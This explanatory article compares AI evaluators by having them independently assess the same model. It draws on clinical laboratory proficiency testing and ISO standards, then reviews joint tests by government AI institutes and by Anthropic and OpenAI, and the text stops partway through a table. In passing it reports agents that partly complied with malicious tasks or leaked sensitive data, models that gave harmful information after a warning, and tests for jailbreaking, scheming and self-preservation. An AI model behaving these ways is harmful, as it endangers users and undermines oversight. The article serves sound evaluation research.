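# Comparing AI evaluators by having them assess the same model independently

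## What an inter-evaluator comparison is

In an inter-evaluator comparison, several evaluators test the same AI model separately and then compare their results. An evaluator is any organisation or team that assesses an AI model and reports a result, such as a government institute, a private testing firm, or a safety team inside the company that built the model. People run these comparisons mainly to learn about the evaluators and their methods, though the results also provide information about the model.

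Inter-evaluator comparisons are needed because a single evaluation can leave the cause of a model's failures unclear. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 61 of 100 programming tasks. The model may have lacked the ability to do the other 39, but some of the tasks may also have been faulty, or the evaluator may have given the model poor tools or cut it off too early. A reader with only that report cannot tell these explanations apart, because each would lower the score in the same way.

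*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a fault of this kind from Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of technical tasks. If a task asks a model to write a script without specifying where to save it, but the automatic check looks in one particular place, a model that saves a working script somewhere else fails. The guide's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts. The guide also describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the expected answer, and the test counted this as a failure.

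### One sample, many laboratories

Medical laboratories faced the same problem long ago. A doctor who receives a blood glucose result cannot tell from the number alone whether the patient is ill or the laboratory made a mistake. The remedy was to send portions of one sample to many laboratories and check whether their results matched.

Pennsylvania pathologists surveyed their state's laboratories in 1946, and the College of American Pathologists followed with a national postal survey in 1949. About 500 of the 650 participants returned results for glucose, urea, chloride, calcium and cholesterol, each at two concentrations. The results varied so much that the college's board delayed publishing them until it had worked out how laboratories could improve. The board also feared that people would misread the figures and use them against pathologists. Two years later the college began supplying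 standard solutions, and its surveys grew into a regular testing programme. A British scheme began sending serum to 200 laboratories in July 1969 and had 420 participants eleven years later, according to *Assessing the analytical quality of the clinical laboratory*.

An inter-evaluator comparison is a kind of interlaboratory comparison, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), an international standard, defines as two or more laboratories testing the same or similar items under conditions the organiser sets in advance. A "laboratory" is any organisation that provides information about items from experimental observation, and an item can be a data set or an artefact, so an AI model fits the definition. Government AI institutes have run a few joint tests along these lines, but nobody yet runs a standing scheme that tests the evaluators themselves.

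### Three reasons to run one

Organisers run these comparisons for different reasons, and the reason changes what the results mean. *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies* (Horwitz, 1994), which recommends terms for chemists, classifies interlaboratory studies by whether the organiser wants to learn about the laboratories, the method or the material.

A proficiency test judges the participants. Each normally uses its own method, and the organiser compares the results with criteria set in advance.

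A collaborative study tests a method. All participants follow the same written instructions exactly, and the organiser measures how much their results still differ. *Summarising the precision statistics from collaborative trials* (Analytical Methods Committee, 2022) puts the cost of each study at as much as £50,000 to £100,000.

The remaining purpose is to assign a value to a reference item, a material that other laboratories will later use to check their own results. The organiser therefore picks the best laboratories and the least biased methods, and publishes the value with its uncertainty.

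Now take one set of results. Five evaluators test the same model and report scores of 58, 60, 61, 63 and 75.

- In a proficiency test, the evaluator that reported 75 probably has something to explain. The organiser would look at its tools, settings and staff.
- In a collaborative study, all five followed the same instructions, so the spread counts against the instructions. They may leave room for evaluators to do different things without noticing. The organiser would also run a statistical test on the 75 before deciding whether to keep it.
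- If the aim was a reference value, the spread becomes uncertainty about that value. A model whose score lies somewhere between 58 and 75 is a poor yardstick, and the organiser should not grade anyone against it until someone has explained the 75.

The last two readings depend on the evaluators being competent. ILAC (2024), the global association for laboratory accreditation, points out in its policy on proficiency testing that comparisons meant to study a method or assign a reference value take the laboratories' competence for granted. In AI nobody has established that competence, so a wide spread in results could come from a vague method, a weak evaluator or both. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, also warn that an evaluator can apply a method properly and the method can still fail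 to support the conclusion. Evaluators could therefore all pass a proficiency test in a method that measures the wrong thing.

Horwitz advised against pursuing several of these aims in one study, though a study designed for one can sometimes serve another. If all the participants in a proficiency test happen to have used the same method, the organiser can also treat the results as a study of that method. He recommended at least five laboratories for meaningful statistics, and the chemists' guidelines of the time specified eight. A study of a very specialised technique may include every laboratory able to perform it, but then the figures may not hold for laboratories new to it. This is arguably the case for the more demanding tests in AI evaluation.

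### Agreement and correctness

Three terms describe how results can differ, and an invented example illustrates all of them. An organiser built the test model and so knows that it can complete 70 of the 100 tasks in the test. Three evaluators each run the whole test three times.

| Evaluator | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Average minus correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 60 | 61 | 60 | −10 |
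| B | 60 | 61 | 62 | 61 | −9 |
| C | 61 | 62 | 63 | 62 | −8 |

Repeatability is how closely one evaluator's results agree when it repeats a test under the same conditions. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), those conditions are the same procedure, operator, equipment and place, within a short time. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which shows how far results typically lie from their average. Here it is 1 point for each evaluator.

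Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different evaluators test the same thing. It takes in the scatter between runs and also the differences between evaluators. The calculation uses variances, which are squared standard deviations:

- The variance between runs is 1.
- The three averages (60, 61 and 62) also have a variance of 1. Since each average rests on three runs, one third of this is left-over scatter between runs, and the evaluators themselves account for the other two thirds.
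- The total is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. Its square root, about 1.3 points, is the reproducibility standard deviation.

ISO defines reproducibility for laboratories that all use the same method. If AI evaluators choose their own methods, the reproducibility figure will also include differences between those methods.

Bias is a consistent difference between an evaluator's results and the correct value, shown in the last column. It has a shared part and an individual part. The average of all nine runs is 61, so the group is 9 points too low. Relative to that average, A is 1 point low, B is level and C is 1 point high.

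The three evaluators agree to within a couple of points, but all of them are wrong by 8 points or more. Close agreement is evidence only about random error, so it does not rule out an error that all three share. Suppose the cause is the fault from Terminal-Bench, and nine of the tasks that the model can do never specify where to save the file. All three evaluators use the same tasks, so the model fails the same nine in all three evaluations. More runs would not fix this, and neither would more evaluators using the same tasks.

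The problem is worse if a fourth evaluator notices the fault, repairs the nine tasks and reports 70, which is 8 points above the nearest other result. An organiser who took the group's average as the truth would mark down the only evaluator that was right. This is why it is better for the assigned value, the result an organiser treats as correct when scoring participants, to come from a source other than the participants.

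Medical laboratories have faced this problem too. According to the laboratory-medicine magazine CLN, proficiency testing in the United States began as a voluntary way to make results comparable between laboratories. In 2003 the College of American Pathologists sent out a sample of human serum and graded each laboratory twice, first against its peers and then against all participants and reference measurement procedures. The second grading was for education only, so a laboratory could fail it and still pass for accreditation if it passed against its peers.

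### The standards that laboratories use

Four standards divide up this work. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes all of them, two jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for the competence of laboratories. Clause 7.7.2 requires a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. This can be a proficiency test or another kind of comparison, but Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) points out that the standard gives no guidance on what the other kinds might be.

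ISO/IEC 17043:2023 requires an organisation that runs proficiency tests to be competent and impartial, and to keep participants' identities confidential unless they agree otherwise. The organisation may contract out some services, but it must design the test, judge performance and approve reports itself.

ISO 5725 covers experiments on a measurement method and defines repeatability, reproducibility and bias. Its first part excludes proficiency testing and applies only to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A success rate over many tasks is close enough to such a value, but a finding such as "the model tried to deceive its user" is not.

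ISO 13528 gives statistical methods for choosing an assigned value in proficiency testing, deciding which deviations are a cause for concern, and calculating scores. It has a chapter on results that are categories instead of numbers, which makes it more useful for AI than ISO 5725 in some cases. In its introduction, ISO (2022) advises that using assigned values and criteria independent of the participants' results generally has advantages.

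The relevant standards for an organiser who wants to test AI evaluators are ISO/IEC 17043 and ISO 13528. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for AI evaluators, based on ISO/IEC 17043, but note that no institution yet exists to accredit or certify them.

### The parts of an AI test

An AI model needs a good deal of software and preparation before it gives a result, whereas a chemist's sample can go into an instrument more or less as it arrives. Evaluators can differ in both the software and the preparation they use.

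The harness is the software that gives the model questions or tasks and scores its answers. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its harness, Inspect, as having three main components: a data set of questions with target answers or grading guidance, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer.

A scaffold is software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Anthropic calls this an "agent harness", which is easily confused with the harness that runs the test. Its engineers stress that testing an AI agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. Two evaluators who test the same model with different scaffolds may therefore get different scores even if neither made an error.

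Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and settings, to bring out a model's full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to seriously misestimate what a model can do. Too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, but tuning too much to one test can also make the estimate wrong, through overfitting.

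A judge model is an AI model that grades another model's output. In the simplest case, it checks whether a free-form answer matches the target. It is cheaper and faster than a human expert, but it can grade the same answer differently if asked again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

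Even with all of these settled, evaluators must agree on the target quantity, meaning exactly what they are measuring and under what test conditions. If a model completes a task on 75% of attempts, its chance of succeeding on all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. One evaluator could report 42% and another 98% for the same behaviour, and both would be correct.

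*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that measurement of AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

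### Exercises that resemble a comparison

In an inter-evaluator comparison, a second evaluator independently assesses the same target quantity on the same model. It does its own elicitation, runs its own tests and reaches its own result. If two evaluators publish scores for the same model without having agreed on the conditions, their assessments are independent, but a difference between their scores is hard to interpret.

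Rerunning another evaluator's code is a much weaker check than an independent assessment. A team that reruns the harness with the same tasks, prompts and scaffold learns whether the code works and how much the score varies between runs, but it inherits every earlier choice, including any broken tasks. Regrading saved answers checks even less, because the model doesn't redo the tasks. Horwitz made the equivalent point about chemistry. A laboratory that repeats only the later steps of an analysis misses the variation introduced by the earlier ones, and a laboratory that repeatedly runs the same prepared solution through an instrument learns only about the instrument.

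Someone reviewing an evaluator's report works from what that evaluator chose to record, so the review produces no second measurement. A good reviewer can still catch a conclusion that the evidence does not support, or a missing detail about the settings. Kalkar and colleagues separate review from reassessment in their proposal for a panel of outside experts, which could either review a contested finding or carry out an additional assessment. Auditing an evaluator's procedures differs from both. Horwitz noted that an audit in chemistry often aims only to document that a laboratory has taken part in performance studies.

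Several teams may also divide one evaluation among themselves, with one testing a model's hacking skills and another its knowledge of biology. Each finding then rests on a single evaluator, so the project is not a comparison, though it can look like one because many organisations sign the result. Horwitz's definition likewise excludes studies that involve several laboratories only because of the volume of work. The teams could make part of the project a real comparison with modest extra work if two of them ran some of the same tasks and kept their results separate until both had reported.

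## What the joint exercises in AI have done and found

Government AI institutes carried out four joint tests of AI models between late 2024 and mid-2026. Three came from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore and Korea ran the fourth on their own. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in 2025. In most of this work, one institute ran the models while others translated, graded or analysed, so only a small part of it allows a comparison between evaluators.

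### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted a proof of concept before its first meeting, in San Francisco, rather than new findings about the model. So it chose well-known public tests, although it thought leading models had probably nearly mastered some of them. The teams met weekly, recorded their settings and used two harnesses, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. All three institutes ran two of the tests.

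| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions |

GSM8K consists of school maths problems. Every team showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore even used the same eight examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the US score. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two settings:

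- Output parsing is how the harness picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser that expects a different format can miss a correct answer.
- The token limit caps how much the model may write (a token is a short chunk of text). If the cap is too low, the harness cuts the model off before it reaches its answer.

Once the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Nearly all of its gap with the US had come from the software around the model. The network did not explain the remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US, which may be due to chance.

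The corrected score is weaker evidence than the original ones, because Singapore produced it after seeing the other results. The teams also looked for a fault only because one score stood out. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they might have agreed on about 90% and had no reason to open the logs.

In SQuAD 2.0, the model is given a passage and questions about it, some of which can't be answered from the passage. Answers get a higher F1 score when their wording overlaps more with the accepted answers. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, and the US team spent extra time tuning its prompt to the test. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's and 5.2 points higher than Singapore's. Because the US team had changed both the reasoning and the instructions, we can't tell from the pilot which change helped.

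All three SQuAD scores could be correct. The UK measured roughly what the model does with a plain request, while the US measured what it can do with a carefully prepared one. The network suggested reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies and discussed registering methods before future tests.

Only the US ran the pilot's remaining test, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages, so the results can be used to assess the model but not to compare evaluators. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US gave the model its reasoning examples in English throughout, and network members thought native speakers could help make later tests fairer.

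### February 2025: ten languages

For the next exercise, the network agreed on more of the set-up in advance. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), using a common format and the same prompting strategy for the cybersecurity tests saved time reconciling logs afterwards. But only the UK ran those tests. It tested the model Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in two languages, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each challenge and prompt. Other members translated tasks and studied the logs.

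The multilingual strand tested whether Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would handle harmful requests safely in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Singapore ran both models in every language. A judge model graded the answers, and then people at the participating institutes graded them too.

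Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones. Both kept Singapore's settings but used slightly different computing environments, to see whether this affected the results. This was the only part of the strand in which two institutes measured the same thing. The chapters on those two languages do not compare the repeat runs with Singapore's, so readers cannot tell how closely the results agreed.

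Vij and colleagues do report how often the judge model disagreed with the human graders. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

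A single disagreement rate can hide a serious weakness. Japan's team published a full breakdown for 400 answers from each of two models. For one model, the judge disagreed with the human graders about acceptability on only 10% of the answers, but it accepted 40 of the 81 that the humans found unacceptable. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so all its errors made the model look better. The judge rated about 90% of the answers acceptable, while the humans rated about 80% acceptable. For the other model, the judge missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers.

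The real disagreement may have been even larger. Japan's team pointed out that the human graders could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided. This probably drew some of them towards the judge's verdict.

Different people also graded different languages, so differences between languages may partly reflect differences between graders. In one case a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French grader thought the answer detailed enough to act on. Canada's team, grading the Cantonese answers, applied Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a request for the text of *The Waste Land* was useless as a test of respect for copyright. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote,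 so differences between graders could explain up to a fifth.

### July 2025: agents

The network then turned to AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks once in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which the agent came across a planted malicious instruction or could easily leak information by accident. Depending on the language, one agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other 14% to 35%.

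Two judge models and people from the participating institutes graded the agents' full records of reasoning and actions. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In some cases an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while a judge might pass it because the agent had not finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both judges were stricter in Mandarin.

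These rates are well above February's, and Seah and colleagues think the increase is probably real, though they warn that the models, risks and languages had changed. The organisers had also begun keeping the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing graders, which could have raised measured disagreement even if the judges were no worse. The rates also exclude tasks that graders marked "not applicable". Some graders used that option readily, while others forced a pass or a fail. A team that excluded its hardest cases this way would tend to make the judges look better.

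France and Korea ran their own variations. France used a different model and rewrote the judge's instructions. Korea compared models of different sizes and tried eleven settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Korea found that temperature had no significant effect on one of the main agents. These variations are useful for studying the method, but they don't repeat Singapore's measurement.

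The cybersecurity strand came closer to a comparison. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia all ran evaluations of two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began from a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python code. Each institute then varied different settings, normally one at a time:

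- They tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. Higher ones reduced one model's success but did not affect the other's.
- They doubled the token limit to 5 million. One model hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but the extra room hardly helped it.
- They changed the prompts and removed individual tools. Neither had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis.
- They looked at the number of attempts. Uncertainty fell over the first five and then levelled off.

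The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any of these settings. In one set of baseline runs, the two models solved about 8% and 10% of the tasks in Cybench, but about 57% and 68% of those in Intercode.

The published results don't show how much it matters who runs the test. Seah and colleagues report success rates by model and benchmark, pooled across the institutes, and their statistical model has terms for the settings but none for the institute. The institutes also varied different settings, so the effect of an institute can't be separated from the effect of the settings it changed. The common baseline could have separated the two if the three institutes had published their baseline scores individually.

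The strand also found a fault that would affect every evaluator who used the same task. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake.

### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published accounts of all three network exercises to code what each member institute did. It has 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it belonged to, and codes the institute as having run models in 13 of them. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its main tests and built its analysis tools.

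Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises and Australia in two. The US, Japan, France, Korea and the EU AI Office did so in one each. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. Canada is a rich country, so national income cannot fully explain who ran models.

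Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the coding has limits. It relies on published documents, so an institute with no recorded runs may have done some that nobody wrote up. The pilot's report names only its three leaders. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative.

Adan and colleagues were interested in who controls evaluation, but someone comparing evaluators needs to know whether two institutes ran the same test and published separate scores.

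| Exercise | Who ran the models | Same test run by more than one institute | Scores set side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 | Yes |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Australia repeating one language each | Japanese and Mandarin | No |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | None | No |
| Fraud and leakage, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | None under the same conditions | No |
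| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | The common baseline | No, pooled |

In most of these exercises, the evaluators shared the work. This produced translations, new tasks and much practical knowledge about grading, and it made sensible use of scarce staff and native speakers. But only the pilot produced independent scores that can be compared, and it covered one model on two fairly easy tests.

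### Singapore and Korea, 2026

Adan and colleagues found no fourth network exercise by October 2026, but two members, the Singapore and Korea institutes, had run a joint test on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes how they tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. In one scenario, an agent must send meeting notes to everyone who attended, including people from another company, but leave out a remark about suing that company.

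The two institutes ran their tests separately. Each wrote six scenarios and ran all twelve in its own software, with its own scaffold and its own versions of the tools. Each gave three agents ten attempts at every scenario, for a total of 360 runs per institute. They shared the agent models, the grading criteria and a fourth model that acted as both judge and simulated user. They also designed the scenarios and reviewed the results together, and they don't describe any step that kept either institute from seeing the other's results early.

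Their scores appear separately. The strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent met all the criteria for doing the task correctly and handling data safely. A less strict measure is the share of individual correctness criteria it met.

| Scenarios from | Agent | Fully correct and safe: Singapore's runs | Fully correct and safe: Korea's runs | Correctness criteria met: Singapore's runs | Correctness criteria met: Korea's runs |
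|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 89.7% | 74.2% |

On the strict measure, the two institutes' results were within five points of each other in five of the six pairs of results, but 23 points apart for Agent B on Singapore's scenarios. On correctness criteria, the institutes also ranked the agents differently. In the Korean scenarios, Singapore found B best and A worst, while Korea found A best and C worst. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even after attempts to align it.

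Part of this disagreement may come from the treatment of unfinished runs. Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, limits that are not directly comparable, and the analysis excluded any run that reached its limit. This removed 17 of Singapore's 180 runs on the Korean scenarios and none of Korea's. The published counts allow a rough check under the harshest assumption, that none of Singapore's excluded runs met any correctness criteria. Singapore's score for Agent C would then fall from 89.7% to 79.0%, and the gap with Korea's score would shrink from 15.5 points to about 5. The gap for B would shrink from 9 points to 2, but the gap for A would grow from about 4 points to 9. Excluding unfinished runs could therefore explain much of the difference for B and C, but not the institutes' overall disagreement.

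The safety scores need similar care. If an agent never sends an email, the judge can't assess whether the email leaked anything, so it marks that criterion "not applicable". For Agent C on the Korean scenarios, this happened with 19.1% of the safety criteria in Korea's runs and 2.5% in Singapore's, so the two institutes' safety scores for C, 80.2% and 84.6%, are based on rather different sets of events. The published results also appear to contain an error. Singapore's safety score for Agent A on the Singaporean scenarios is given as 80.0%, but the counts beside it, 242 of 284, give 85.2%, which is much closer to Korea's 87.7%.

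The judge did better here than in the network's exercises. In a sample of about a tenth of the runs, people agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues attribute this to narrow factual criteria, such as whether any email contained an API key (a kind of password for software). But both institutes used the same judge, so any consistent mistake it makes would affect both sets of results.

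This is the closest that government institutes have come to an inter-evaluator comparison of AI agents. Its main weakness as a test of the evaluators is that only two took part and nobody knew the right answer. When one institute reports 58% and the other 35%, readers cannot tell from the scores alone which is wrong, or whether both are.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies also reported results for their own models, so the two sets of tests covered many of the same models.

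OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests. OpenAI looked at jailbreaking, made-up facts, scheming, and whether a model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict. Anthropic relied heavily on simulated situations to look for flattery, self-preservation, and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreaking tests. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to go along with harmful requests.

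These results can't establish that each company went easy on its own models. Both findings could be correct, since a model may resist one kind of pressure and give in to another. A company also uses its own tests while it develops a model and fixes many of the problems they reveal, so its models will tend to do well on those tests even if it runs them fairly. Engineers usually know better how to prompt and configure a model they built themselves, which may also affect the results.

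All of these explanations remain open because each company ran only its own tests, so the evaluator and the test changed together. To separate their effects, both companies would have to run both sets of tests on the same models. If Anthropic and OpenAI each ran OpenAI's jailbreaking tests on Claude Opus 4 and got different scores, the difference would have to come from how they ran the tests, or from chance. If they got the same score, but Anthropic's own tests still made Claude look better, the difference would come from the tests.

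## Writing the protocol: what is measured, what is fixed and who knows what

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results were hard to compare because each company chose its own tests. An organiser can prevent this by writing a protocol before anyone runs the model. The protocol sets out what the evaluators will measure, which choices they may make for themselves, and what they may know about each other's work.

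### The target quantity

"How well the model does on this benchmark" is too vague to be a target quantity. It doesn't specify whether evaluators should measure what the model does with a plain request or the most it can do with careful preparation. The UK and US scores on SQuAD 2.0 in the 2024 pilot differed in roughly this way. According to UK AISI's February 2026 statement, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of government institutes agree that either can be the right one to measure, depending on the objective.

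The table specifies both kinds for an invented set of 400 programming tasks.

| | Ordinary performance | Best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 1 March, on the developer's own service, safeguards on | Same version and service, safeguards off |
| Scored tasks | Tasks 301–400 | Tasks 301–400 |
| Prompt and scaffold | The developer's defaults | The evaluator's choice, after at most 80 staff hours and $20,000 of model use on tasks 1–300 |
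| Limits | 1 million tokens per attempt, no internet | Same |
| Success | The final files pass the automatic checks | Same |
| Score | Chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the scored tasks | Same |

The cap on effort matters because "best performance" has no definite value without one. Another week of work might always raise the score.

The tasks used for tuning also need to be separate from the scored tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning a set-up on the same tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a handful more for early exploration. A lone evaluator has to enforce this separation itself, but in a comparison the organiser can withhold the scored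 tasks until each evaluator has submitted its final prompts and scaffold.

Even careful methods can rank models differently if they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the output against the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the items on the grading lists in October 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the software engineering version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

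A November round covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. A high index ranking therefore didn't show that a model could meet that standard.

These results could all be right. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, whereas Epoch's work tasks require a model to gather context and use judgement. Chance may also contribute, because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If all tasks counted equally, one task could move a model's average by up to nine points. Mantell and Stewart also give Fable 5.1 an index score of 166, two points above Lee's figure. Epoch may have recalculated the index in between, which is a good reason to name the exact version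 of a test or index in the protocol.

If one evaluator had used the index in October and another had used the work tasks, they could have disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was the better model without either making a mistake. An organiser who wants to learn about the evaluators has to rule out this kind of disagreement first.

### Fixed and free protocols

The main choice is how much of the work to prescribe. In a fixed protocol, every evaluator uses the organiser's prompts, scaffold, limits and grading rules. This tests whether evaluators can carry out instructions. In a free protocol, the organiser sets the quantity to measure and evaluators use their own methods. This tests their whole practice, including elicitation, which is usually what a client wants to know.

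An evaluator with poor judgement can do well under a fixed protocol, and the organiser's mistakes affect every evaluator. Under a free protocol, so many things differ between evaluators that a gap in their scores is hard to explain.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to keep scoring criteria and graders the same, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as the purpose requires. That is sensible for comparing models, but in a comparison of evaluators, grading is one of the skills being compared, and in the network's own exercises judge models missed many unacceptable answers. One solution is for each evaluator to grade its own transcripts and for a single panel then to regrade them all. Differences between evaluators' results that disappear under the panel's grades came from grading, and any that remain came from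 how the evaluators ran the model or from chance.

An organiser can also run both protocols in two stages, with the same evaluators, model and scored tasks. The free stage should come first, because evaluators who have seen the organiser's prompts and scaffold may borrow from them, and their free results would then agree more closely than they would under the evaluators' normal practice. Nobody should see any scores until both stages are over.

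In the fixed stage, differences can come only from how the evaluators carried out the instructions, from the computers and services they used, or from chance. The free stage adds differences in elicitation and judgement. Subtracting an evaluator's fixed score from its free score gives a rough measure of what its own methods contributed. Suppose three evaluators report these scores:

| Evaluator | Free stage | Fixed stage | Difference |
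|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 60 | +14 |
| B | 62 | 61 | +1 |
| C | 66 | 52 | +14 |

If the organiser had run only the free stage, C would have looked better than B. The fixed stage suggests that C is good at elicitation but has some fault in how it runs tests, which probably also lowered its free score. B runs tests properly but adds almost nothing of its own. If all three fixed scores had been far apart, the organiser would have had to suspect its own instructions before blaming any evaluator.

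The second stage costs much less than the first because the evaluators do no elicitation. An organiser short of money could run it on fewer tasks, but should then compare the two stages only on those tasks.

### What to settle before the first run

**Number of runs.** A model with a 70% success rate on 100 tasks might always complete the same 70, or it might have a 70% chance of completing each one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) stresses this difference because developers can fix a known set of failures more easily than unpredictable ones. The difference also affects how many runs a comparison needs, because every run gives 70 in the first case, while in the second the standard deviation of a single run is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 points, if attempts are independent.

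A gap between two evaluators contains the chance variation of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, about 6.5 points. Two evaluators who each did one run, and made no mistakes, would therefore differ by up to 13 points in 95% of cases (1.96 × 6.5). Averaging over several runs divides this by the square root of their number:

| Runs by each evaluator | Gap that chance alone could produce (95% of cases) |
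|---|---|
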